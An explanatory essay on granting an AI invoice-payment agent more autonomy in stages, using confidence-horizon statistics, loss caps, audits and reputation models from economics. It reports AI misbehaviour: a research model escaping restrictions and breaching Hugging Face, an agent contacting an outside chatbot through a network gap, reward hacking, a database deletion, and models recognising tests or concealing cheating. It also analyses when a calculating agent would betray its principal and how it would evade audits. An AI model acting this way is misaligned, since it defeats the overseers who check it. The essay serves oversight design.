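The first 3,000 or so reviews are by far the most valuable. They cost $6,000 and are enough to rule out a misdirected-payment rate of 1 in 1,000, which would cost $20 per invoice. The other 27,000 only lower that limit to 1 in 10,000. They cost nine times as much and guard against smaller losses, so they are harder to justify.

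The full proof is worth paying for if the company expects to use the same agent for years, because it then saves up to $100,000 a year in reviews. A company with ten invoices a day would need 12 years to complete the test, and would almost certainly change its agent before then. Reviewing every invoice costs that company only $5,000 a year, so it should keep reviewing them all.

A safeguard can also cost less than proving that an agent's error rate is low. The larger company receives about 500 invoices a year with changed bank details. If it costs $10 to confirm each change by telephone, the calls cost $5,000 a year. If 90% of misdirected payments involve changed details and the calls stop all of those, the company can tolerate 1 misdirected payment in 1,000 before the calls and still meet its limit of 1 in 10,000. Establishing that rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean reviews, so the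 calls and reviews together cost about $11,000 in the first year, compared with $60,000 for reviews alone.

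## Widening the agent's freedom in stages

The invoice company needs about 30,000 clean invoices before it can permanently let its agent make payments unchecked. But it could decide one month at a time. If the agent is likely to get through the next month without misdirecting a payment, the company could let it work for that month, then reassess with a longer record. Each decision only has to hold for a month, so it takes less evidence. A bad agent also does less damage before the company finds out, as long as someone keeps checking the results.

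### The confidence horizon

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how long such a stage can be, using self-driving cars as an example. That length is the confidence horizon, which is how much further a system may operate before the chance of a failure exceeds an accepted limit. A principal who accepts a 5% chance of a failure ends or reviews the stage at the point where that chance would reach 5%.

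An upper bound on the failure rate is a poor guide to this point. If an agent misdirected exactly 1 payment in 10,000, which is the company's bound after 30,000 clean invoices, it would have only a 37% chance of completing the next 10,000 without a failure. Bishop and colleagues consider planning on that figure needlessly pessimistic, because it ignores the possibility that the agent doesn't have the fault at all.

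They start instead with the principal's confidence θ, before the record begins, that the system is free of the fault and will never fail in this way. Otherwise the fault is present and causes failures at some rate p. After n clean tasks, the probability that the next m are also clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The numerator is the chance of n + m clean tasks, and the denominator is the chance of the n already completed. Nobody knows p, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest result. That value is in the middle, because an agent that fails often would have failed already, and one that almost never fails would probably get through the next stage too. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that no other set of beliefs consistent with θ gives a lower probability.

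### How far the next step can go

Suppose the agent has handled 10,000 invoices without misdirecting a payment, and the company has no grounds for any θ. If it treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m tasks are clean after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For 95% assurance, m can be at most (n + 1)/19, or about 5% of the record. The company could therefore let the agent handle 526 more invoices, less than three days' work. The risks of these small steps also add up. Going from 1,000 clean invoices to 30,000 would take 67 steps, and under the same prior the agent would have only a 3% chance of completing them without a failure.

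Now suppose the company was 90% confident from the start that the agent was practically free of the fault, and wants it to handle another 10,000 invoices. With x standing for (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula becomes

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is lowest, at 0.974, when x is 0.487, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 in 13,900. The company therefore has at least 97% assurance for the next 10,000 invoices. If it had assumed that every failure rate was equally likely, it would have had about 50%. The total risk is also limited this time, because the company is 90% confident that the agent will never fail in this way. The chance of a failure over all future stages together is therefore at most 10%.

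The table, from Bishop and colleagues' results, shows the starting confidence needed for longer and shorter stages.

| Length of the next stage | θ for 95% assurance | θ for 99% assurance |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the record | 50% | 86% |
| Same as the record | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times the record | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times the record | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times the record | 95% | 99% |

If a stage is 100 times as long as the record, the record adds almost nothing, and the principal is relying on their starting beliefs. A company that started with 90% confidence and wanted 99% assurance could make its next stage at most about 29% as long as its record.

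Strigini and Povyakalo warn against assuming that if the fault is present, every failure rate is equally likely. This implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average, which looks cautious but makes a short clean record seem to rule out a fault. With θ at 50% and 100 clean tasks, that assumption gives 99.5% assurance for the next 100, while the worst case gives 83%. The company should also recalculate each stage from its original θ and the whole record, so that it doesn't count the same invoices twice.

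Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment, but not for a complex machine-learning system. The company would therefore have to base its 90% confidence on the program that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts.

"Practically free" must also mean a failure rate low enough to ignore over the stage. A rate of 1 in 10 million would add only about 0.1% to the chance of a failure over 10,000 invoices. The company's earlier goal of 1 in 100,000 is too high for this purpose. If the company is 90% confident only that the agent meets that goal, its assurance for the next 10,000 invoices drops from 97% to 88%.

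### Growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is a number of tasks, so an agent that gets more work reaches it sooner. At 200 invoices a day, the next 10,000 take 50 working days. If the company opened the agent to its other offices and the load rose to 2,000 a day, they would take five working days.

Bishop and colleagues calculated this effect for fleets of vehicles. In most of their examples, the next stage can involve five times as much driving as the fleet has already done. Reaching 95% assurance at that ratio requires a starting confidence of 92%. A test fleet of constant size that has run for two months without an accident can then run for another ten months.

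The next stage is shorter for a growing fleet. If vehicles join at a steady rate, total driving increases with the square of elapsed time. The record and the next stage together can contain six times as much driving as the record alone, and the fleet reaches that total after √6, or about 2.45, times as long as the record took. One year without an accident therefore supports about another year and a half, instead of the five years it would support for a fleet of constant size.

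A sudden expansion shortens the horizon more than a gradual one. In one example, five industrial vehicles run for two years, which supports another ten years at that size. If ten new vehicles then join every month, the horizon falls to 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it at or above 15.4 months. A shorter horizon leaves less time to notice a problem and react, even though no vehicle has become less safe. If suppliers typically take a month to report a missing payment, the invoice company shouldn't let its horizon fall below a month.

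These calculations make the same assumptions as the constant-rate model, and they require the next stage to contain the same mix of work as the record. Bishop and colleagues note that a single test car can't cover all the regions where a future fleet will drive. They expect the assumptions to suit machines with narrow tasks, such as trucks in a mine, much better than self-driving cars that get frequent upgrades. An agent that only pays invoices also has a narrow task, but its model may change as often as a car's software.

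A single failure also invalidates the argument, because it proves the fault is present. The horizon is therefore stricter than necessary when the principal can tolerate a few failures.

### Capping the loss

The company can also give the agent more freedom by limiting how much each failure can cost. Suppose the agent may pay up to $500 without approval, and a misdirected payment loses only the amount paid. The company allows $2 per invoice for misdirected payments, so the tolerable rate for these smaller payments rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2/500, or 0.4%. It takes 748 clean payments to establish that the agent meets this rate.

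| Largest payment without approval | Tolerable rate of misdirected payments | Clean payments for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.4% | 748 |
| $2,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| $5,000 | 0.04% | 7,488 |
| No cap | 0.01% | 29,956 |

If 60% of invoices are for $500 or less, the agent handles 120 of them a day and can finish the 748 payments in seven working days. After that, the clerk checks only the other 80 invoices a day. Over the 150 days that a full test would take, reviews would cost about $26,000 instead of $60,000. If the agent misdirects 1 payment in 10,000, the company would lose less than $900 on unchecked payments over the same period. If the agent's error rate were at the 0.4% limit, the company would lose as much as it saved on reviews, so the cap saves money only if the error rate is lower.

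The company also no longer needs its uncertain estimate of the average loss, because the cap limits the loss on any single payment to $500.

Even with a $500 cap on each payment, a corrupted supplier list could misdirect all 120 small payments in a day and lose the company up to $60,000, so the company also needs a daily cap. Someone could also get around the per-payment cap by splitting a $5,000 invoice into ten. A program the agent can't change should therefore enforce both caps and add up payments to the same supplier. When the harm isn't financial, the nearest equivalent is to make actions reversible, for example by having a coding agent work on a copy of the database.

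A clean record on small payments doesn't show that the agent is ready for large ones. Fraudsters have little reason to forge an email about a $300 invoice, so the agent may not face a convincing forgery until the company raises the cap.

### A ladder of autonomy

These methods can be combined to give the agent more freedom in stages. It might start by suggesting payments, then make them after approval, then within limits, and finally with only a sample audited. Here is a version for misdirected payments.

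| Rung | Conditions for entry | Record needed to move up | What moves the agent down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest: the clerk makes every payment | No serious errors on test invoices, including forged emails | 149 suggestions in a row with the right account | Correcting the agent takes longer than doing the work, so the company stops using it |
| Act after approval: the agent prepares each payment and the clerk approves it | The company saves the agent's version before corrections and measures the clerk's catch rate | 748 clean payments of up to $500, or 935 if the clerk catches 80% of failures | Any attempt to pay without approval |
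| Act within limits: payments of up to $500 need no approval | A separate program enforces the caps and the list of confirmed accounts | 29,956 clean payments above $500, or 8,300 with defensible 90% confidence in a goal of 1 in 100,000 | Two misdirected payments within 1,000 |
| Act with sampled audit: the clerk checks changed bank details and a random sample of the rest | Someone can stop payments at once, and the clerk picks the sample after the agent has finished | None, because audits continue | One misdirected payment sends that kind of invoice back to approval |

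The rule of two in 1,000 separates good agents from bad ones fairly well. An agent that misdirects 1 payment in 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of triggering it in any 1,000 payments, while one that misdirects 1 in 100 is almost certain to. The company should still look for the cause after a single failure, but a loss of at most $500 doesn't justify withdrawing the agent's freedom after every failure.

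At 80 large invoices a day, the 29,956 payments would take about a year and a half of working days. It would be sensible for many companies to leave the agent on the third rung, where it already handles most invoices alone. The agent can also be on different rungs for different work. Within a week, it might be choosing cost codes with a sample of its choices audited, while the clerk still approves its payments.

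Moving the agent up a stage should take longer than moving it down, because wrongly keeping a good agent under review costs $2 an invoice, while wrongly trusting a bad one can cost $20,000 at a time. A new model, a new kind of supplier, a fall in the clerk's catch rate and a rise in blocked payments are all reasons to move the agent down, even if there has been no loss. Permission should lapse at the confidence horizon unless someone renews it. Otherwise, a stage meant to last two months can become permanent because nobody looked at it again.

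After a repair, the agent should complete a full new record of interactions or the rest of the old count, whichever is longer, before it returns to its previous stage.

### How Waymo, Anthropic and OpenAI widen use

Waymo removes one safeguard at a time when it starts service in a city. Its cars first drive with a specialist on board, then carry employees without one, then people on an interest list, and finally anyone. In Houston, Waymo carried more than 100,000 people from the list between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone. Waymo (2022) described a similar plan for downtown Phoenix, where employees would ride with a specialist at the wheel before invited members of the public did.

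Waymo draws on existing evidence when it enters a new city. Its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company compares the cars' driving there with a proven baseline, adjusts the software for local differences where necessary, and validates the changes. Freeways and new vehicles still get their own stages. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways. When it introduced a new Hyundai model, it put a specialist back on board, although its fleet had already driven over 270 million miles without a driver. For the invoice company, this would mean moving a new kind of work or a changed agent back to a lower rung.

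Anthropic expanded automated approval in Claude Code in stages, by type of customer. Auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval, was optional at first. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, while large organisations still had to opt in so that their administrators could review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps.

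Auto mode has its own demotion rule. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a good trigger because it responds to risky attempts before they cause harm. But it returns control to users, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did in Anthropic's own study. Three blocks in a row may make a user more alert, though the study didn't test that. Anthropic also keeps some actions out of auto mode. For example, the check should never approve sending secrets outside, so a user who wants that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

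Anthropic supported the change partly with real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did. A principal whose work differs from the average user's should check some of its own sessions before accepting the new default.

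OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research inside a restricted environment, use by staff, and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each new stage. Research models train without internet access, but the version for staff can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Before public release, it also reviews the monitoring warnings from the period of staff use.

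Restrictions have failed even at the most restricted stage. In July 2026, a research model escaped its restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident, along with early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities, as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. On September 20, an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took another two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. It can now stop a research model's output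 within 35 seconds of an order.

A low level of freedom is therefore safe only if the agent can't get round its limits, and demotion protects the principal only once someone has carried it out. If that took two and a half hours of a working day, the invoice agent would handle about 60 invoices in the meantime.

### Who bears the risk while the principal learns

All of these roll-outs expose people to a system before anyone can prove it is safe. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that this is sometimes responsible. Only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, so some uncertainty will remain when large-scale use begins. If the cars would prevent crashes that human drivers cause, waiting also allows those crashes to happen.

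They illustrate the problem with a developer that has collected 100 million miles of road data to build its simulations. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from that data. If 100 different dangers are each that rare, about 37 will be missing, and one of those will turn up about every 2.7 million miles. More simulation won't find them, because the developer doesn't know to simulate them.

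Koopman and Wagner would accept the remaining uncertainty if the developer tests as much as is practicable, follows sound engineering practice, learns from operation, and has a strong safety culture. Even for a small pilot, the evidence must already support an expectation that the car is safe enough, though the margin of error may include unacceptable outcomes. They reject releasing a poor system with a promise to fix it later, and they expect developers to act on near misses instead of waiting for several deaths.

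The objection is that the first people exposed take on the most risk, and not all of them have agreed to it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how large the early risk can be. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a new aircraft has at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight, but if they are wrong the chance could be 1 in 1,000. The risk on the first flight could then be as high as 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the limit they claimed. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that they are wrong, so claiming an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would hardly reduce it.

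The same reasoning applies to the invoice company. If it is 90% confident that the agent misdirects no more than 1 payment in 100,000, and thinks the rate could otherwise be as high as 1 in 100, the risk on the first payment could be about 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 clean payments, the risk on the next one is at most about 1 in 20,000. This is another reason for the clerk to check the early payments, even if the company plans to check few of the later ones. If the clerk can't check them, capping each payment at $500 would cut the expected loss on the first one from as much as $20 to 50 cents.

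Staging partly answers the objection because fewer people are exposed to the system while it is most dangerous. Waymo's employees ride before the public does and can refuse, but the pedestrians around them can't. Koopman and Wagner say a safety target should consider whether a car puts vulnerable road users at greater risk, because a lower average death rate could hide this. The case for learning by deployment is much stronger when the people exposed have agreed, or when the principal can fully remedy any harm, than when a failure could kill a bystander.

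The invoice company's suppliers are bystanders of this kind. A small supplier whose payment goes to the wrong account may miss its own payroll, and the company's $20,000 average doesn't include that loss. The company should either add such losses to its calculation or promise to pay the supplier again immediately, so that the company bears the cost of its own experiment.

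## When an agent may behave well only while it is watched

Giving an agent more freedom in stages assumes that it will behave at the next stage as it did at the last. This is reasonable if its failures are mistakes, which don't depend on whether anyone is watching, but not if the agent behaves well to gain freedom and will act differently once it has it. Such an agent need not be malicious or conscious. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) point out in *Friend or Foe* that it is enough for the agent's effective objective to differ from its designer's.

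### Why a clean record can't tell the two apart

Suppose the invoice company thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent is calculating. A calculating agent would pay every invoice as carefully as a well-meaning one while the clerk checks, and send money to the wrong accounts once the checks stop. Let L be the chance that a well-meaning agent completes n checked invoices without misdirecting a payment. The calculating agent has the same chance, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that the agent is calculating, given a clean record, is

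0.05 × L / (0.05 × L + 0.95 × L) = 0.05

L cancels out, so the probability is still 5% after 100 invoices, 30,000 or a million.

A clean record can even slightly raise the probability that an agent is calculating. A well-meaning agent that misdirects 1 payment in 100,000 has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 invoices without a failure. If a calculating agent would take extra care under observation and never fail, a clean record over those invoices raises the probability that the agent is calculating from 5% to 6.6%. If a calculating agent would instead be careless and misdirect 1 checked payment in 1,000, then 3,000 clean invoices reduce that probability from 5% to about 0.3%.

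The remaining 5% chance can matter more than all the agent's honest mistakes. Misdirecting a full day's 200 payments would cost $4 million at the company's average loss of $20,000 per payment. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $200,000, as much as the agent saves in a year. A confidence bound doesn't cover this loss because it applies only to work done under the same conditions as the record, which include someone checking the work.

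### Building trust in order to spend it

Economists studied this problem in people and firms long before AI agents existed. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Because only actions can show reliability, the other person benefits from building a reputation by providing accurate information or useful services. In some situations, that person then benefits from exploiting the reputation.

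*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows how long someone can keep up such a pretence. In the model, a chain store faces a series of possible rivals, one market at a time. Fighting a rival costs the store more than sharing the market. In the last market the store has no reason to fight, so the rival enters. The rival in the second-to-last market can foresee this and enters too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

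The result changes if rivals think there is even a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. A store that doesn't enjoy it will still fight any early rival, because giving in once would reveal the truth and lead all the others to enter. Since both kinds of store would fight, rivals learn nothing from an early fight, and the probability they assign to the store enjoying it stays the same. A rival stays out as long as that probability is above bⁿ, where n is the number of markets left, b is what a rival gains by entering unopposed, and 1 − b is what it loses if the store fights. With b at one half and a probability of 1 in 1,000, rivals stay out until about the last ten markets, whether the series began with 20 or 20,000.

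*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) adapts the model to hiring. In each of five periods, a board chooses between a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it, and a more able one, who is worth 1 if they work loyally and nothing if they don't. The board thinks the able candidate has a one in three chance of being loyal. If it were hiring for only one period, it would choose the safe candidate. Over five periods, it hires the able one for at least the first four, because even a disloyal candidate wants to keep the post.

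| Period | What a disloyal candidate does | Board's belief that the candidate is loyal, after seeing loyal work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Works loyally | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | Works loyally with a 50% chance | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | Works disloyally if hired | – |

The board learns nothing from three periods of perfect work, but its choices are still worth about 4.2 on average over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. The invoice company likewise benefits from 30,000 correct payments whatever the agent's motives, but it would be wrong to treat those payments as evidence of how the agent will behave unchecked.

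In these models, pretenders stop behaving well when they have few future gains left to protect. An AI agent could reach that point just before its planned replacement, so the company shouldn't relax its checks then.

### When rising stakes expose the agent

A principal who controls the stakes can make waiting less attractive. In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) model a principal who chooses stakes α between 0 and 1 in each period. If the agent cooperates, both gain α. If it betrays the principal, it gains αx, the principal loses a multiple of α, and the relationship ends. The agent values each period at δ times the one before.

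At constant stakes, cooperating forever is worth α/(1 − δ) to the agent. If δ is 0.95, an agent with x above 20 will therefore betray the principal eventually. It can gain αx by doing so now, or α + δα′x by cooperating once more and betraying at the next level of stakes, α′. It does better to act now if

α′/α < (1 − 1/x)/δ

For an agent with x = 40, the right-hand side is 1.026. The agent betrays the principal immediately, while the stakes are low, if the stakes grow by less than 2.6% per period, and waits if they grow faster. Agents with more to gain from betrayal are less patient, so they reveal themselves sooner.

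The invoice company's stages are poorly designed by this standard. If an agent expects its payment limit to rise from $500 to $2,000, stealing $500 now is better for it than waiting only if it thinks it has less than about a one in four chance of still being in service when the limit rises. A long period at low stakes followed by a large jump is a good way to find mistakes, but it rewards a dishonest agent for waiting. Raising the limit in many small steps, on a schedule the agent doesn't know, would make waiting less attractive.

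In Hua and Watson's model, the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and cooperation is possible whatever mix of agents the principal might face. Watson's earlier *Starting Small and Commitment* reached a similar conclusion for two partners who doubt each other, and found that the good and bad types separate quickly.

How the stakes should grow depends on whether the principal wants to expose a calculating agent or keep it behaving well. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser and a decision-maker who may be biased. In this model, it is better to keep a biased decision-maker behaving well, because exposing them early would end a useful exchange of information. The larger the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow. A principal who used the same approach to expose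 a calculating agent would give it a reason to behave well until the stakes rose.

### Tests the agent can't recognise

Another approach is to hide from the agent which tasks are real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show that a test is worthless if a misaligned agent recognises it, because the agent will pass and then pursue its own goals in real use. If the agent can't tell a test from real work, behaving well might waste its only real opportunity to pursue those goals, but behaving badly might mean failing a test and losing that opportunity.

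In their model, the agent gains R by behaving badly in real use, loses 1 by behaving well there, and gets nothing if the principal never deploys it. It also forgets each test before the next, so it has to behave well with the same probability γ every time. If the principal deploys it only after N clean tests, its expected payoff is

γᴺ × [(1 − γ)R − γ]

which is highest when γ = NR/[(N + 1)(R + 1)].

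With R at 1 and three tests, the agent behaves well with probability γ = 3/8, so it has only a 5% chance of passing all three. A clean result would cut the company's suspicion from 5% to about 0.3%, which no number of recognisable tests could do. An agent with more to gain is harder to expose. With R at 99 and 100 tests, it behaves well 98% of the time and has a 14% chance of passing them all. But it would also behave well 98% of the time in real use, because it couldn't tell real use from a test.

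The calculation assumes that a well-meaning agent never fails a test. Chen and colleagues also show that hidden tests can expose misaligned agents even if the agents get some clues about which tasks are real, as long as the principal runs enough tests and commits in advance to how the results will decide deployment. If the agent remembers earlier tests, the principal can randomize the number of tests. But this works only if the principal commits to sometimes deploying an agent that may be misaligned and, if it is, will certainly misbehave.

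AI models sometimes recognise tests. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in real use, but the principal can no longer rely on the test to show that.

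The invoice company could make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by mixing test invoices into the ordinary queue, while a separate program blocks their payment. A batch of test invoices that arrived on a Sunday from unknown suppliers would be much easier to recognise.

### Limits that don't depend on a record

Fudenberg and Liang ask how a designer should restrict an AI system whose alignment remains unknown. In their main example, the system chooses which patients to treat. A treatment that helps scores 1, one that harms scores −1, and no treatment scores 0. The system tries to either maximise or minimise the total score.

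The designer scores every design by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, without estimating the probability of each. They can fix the share of patients the system treats and limit how much its data reveal about who will benefit. Suppose treatment would help four patients in nine, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8.

| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
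|---|---|---|---|
| Treat 4/9 of patients, with unrestricted data | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 1/6 of patients, with data that can't single out patients whose chance of benefiting is below 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

Limiting the share of patients treated is not enough. With unrestricted data, every unit gained in the best case means losing a unit in the worst case, because the data that identify whom to help also identify whom to harm. Restricting the data improves that trade-off. An aligned system can still find patients who are certain to benefit, but at least a third of the patients chosen by a misaligned system will also benefit. Where treatment usually fails, the designer should allow data that reveal clear benefit and limit data that reveal clear harm. Where treatment usually works, the designer should do the reverse.

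The designer should also delegate close calls first. In a second example, treatment helps 44% of younger adults, 70% of middle-aged adults and 10% of the oldest patients. As the designer becomes more cautious, they stop relying on the system for the oldest group first and the youngest last. No restriction on the data can guarantee that the oldest patients the system selects have more than a 10% chance of benefiting.

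By the same logic, the invoice agent should see whatever helps it confirm that an invoice is genuine, but not the audit schedule or a list of suppliers who rarely chase missing payments. A cap on losses also works whatever the agent's motives. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, while delegating particular kinds can be rational with weaker alignment.

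Fudenberg and Liang's system makes its decisions once, so the designer can't learn from a record. They leave learning from a record to future work, along with systems that are only partly aligned. Treating every misaligned system as an enemy is too pessimistic for most work, and the principal loses some of the benefit of a good agent. But it limits the damage a misaligned system can do, however well that system pretends to be aligned.

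### What random audits can do

Audits can catch a calculating agent after it starts to misbehave. Suppose the company audits 10% of payments at random, and each audit has an 89% chance of detecting a misdeed, the catch rate of Anthropic's automated check. The company then has a 0.10 × 0.89 = 8.9% chance of catching any one misdeed, and a 1 − 0.911ᵏ chance of catching at least one of k misdeeds.

| Misdeeds | Chance of catching at least one |
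|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 33 | 95% |

On average, the company would catch the agent at its eleventh misdeed. Audits therefore work well against repeated small thefts but poorly against a single large one. The 89% catch rate is also too high for a calculating agent, which would choose something subtler than the commands in Anthropic's test. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's human testers, the company would need 219 misdeeds to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The company must also audit promptly, or the agent could commit all its misdeeds before anyone reads the first result.

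Audits can also deter misconduct. If the agent keeps its gain even when an audit catches it, an 8.9% chance of being caught deters it only if the penalty is more than 11 times the gain. The company can do better by auditing large payments before they go out and only a random sample of small ones.

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, support this arrangement for an agent that knows more than the principal but wants to spend too much. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is to let the agent spend freely up to a threshold and require an audit above it. It is never best to audit all spending, however low the cost. Their model assumes that audits reveal the truth perfectly and that the principal can punish the agent for lying.

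### Whether deterrence works on an AI system

A company can fire a clerk, withhold pay or call the police, but it can't fine an AI agent, and Chen and colleagues assume that the principal has no way to punish one. The company can still shut the agent down, replace it or ask the supplier to retrain it, though these measures deter the agent only if it acts as though its future opportunities matter.

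*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, cautions that economists' models of delegation are brittle and that AI systems will probably be very different from people, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers above. The models still suggest a link between patience and deterrence. An agent that gives no weight to the future has nothing to lose from getting caught, but it also has no reason to spend months building trust. If an agent is patient enough to wait, it must value something in the future, and the principal may be able to threaten that.

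Deterrence fails when one misdeed would achieve everything the agent wants. The agent would lose nothing by being shut down afterwards, so the principal has to make that misdeed impossible or limit what the agent can achieve by it.

Random audits are useful even if they deter nothing. If a company catches one copy of an agent misbehaving, it has a reason to suspend every copy with the same model and instructions, whereas the company would learn little about its other clerks from catching a dishonest one. Random audits are therefore more valuable when many principals use the same agent and report what they find.

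### Error or strategy

Agents sometimes break rules to complete tasks, and how often they do varies widely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set of mostly software tasks. Rates also differ between agents, even between those that were almost equally accurate in Princeton's tests.

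An agent that cheats in front of its evaluators leaves a record of failures, so the methods for measuring a failure rate apply to it, unlike an agent that deliberately waits until it is unwatched. Sceptics argue that most current failures are visible errors of this kind or plain confusion. In two cases that don't look planned, Operator misread a discount as a price, and Replit's agent deleted a database while its owner was working with it.

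In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found evidence against a stable hidden aim in the models they tested. They separated the models' errors into a consistent part, which would come from pursuing the wrong goal, and a part that varies at random between attempts. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the random share of their errors. This result can't rule out an agent that plans to make no unusual errors until later.

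For an agent that pays invoices, honest error is probably the larger risk today, and 5% may be far too high an estimate of the chance that the agent is calculating. The company could partly test for this by choosing half the invoices at random, telling the agent that a clerk will check those, and then reviewing all of them. Honest errors should be equally common in both halves. If the agent picked the wrong cost code on 1% of announced invoices and 3% of the others, about 770 invoices in each half, or eight working days' worth in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference would be a strong warning, but finding none would be weaker evidence, since an agent might behave well on cost codes and still misuse a larger opportunity.

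### Evidence other than behaviour

Further evidence can reduce the 5% only if a calculating agent is less likely to produce it than a well-meaning one. Suppose a check of the model's internal activity would raise an alarm for 90% of calculating agents and 10% of well-meaning ones. If the check raised no alarm, the 5% would fall to about 0.6%, a larger drop than 30,000 clean invoices would produce.

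Those two percentages are hard to find out. Researchers can train models to misbehave when given a signal and test whether a detector flags them, but an aim that arose by accident in training may look different inside the model. The invoice company can't run such checks without access to the model's internals, so it would have to ask the supplier for the results, including the false alarms and the kinds of model tested.

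The agent's written reasoning is easier to obtain, and it sometimes includes an explicit intention to cheat. Such a statement is valuable evidence, but its absence is less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) found that strong training against such statements can produce models that still cheat but no longer say so. A supplier that wants to use the reasoning as evidence should therefore avoid training the model to produce reasoning that looks good.

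How the supplier trained the model is also evidence. If the supplier rewarded the model for passing checks that it could pass by cheating, the principal has more reason to be suspicious. Lee and See call these grounds for trust "process" and "purpose". They are harder to measure than performance, but a calculating agent can't improve them by behaving well.

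## How people's trust grows, and how to keep it in line with the record

People who use AI agents watch them work and gradually let them do more. Few calculate a confidence bound before they stop checking. Whether their trust matches an agent's reliability depends on how well they learn from experience, which is harder when failures are rare.

### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience. At the time, Anthropic had not yet made its automated check the default, so the agent asked users to approve each action unless they turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people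 with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

Anthropic's explanation is that people become better supervisors. New users approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, gives this some support. Each instruction from an expert in the subject set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' ended in a verified success, compared with 4% of the novices'. But expertise here means knowledge of the task, which a user may still lack after 750 sessions, and Claude rated both the expertise and the success by reading the same transcripts.

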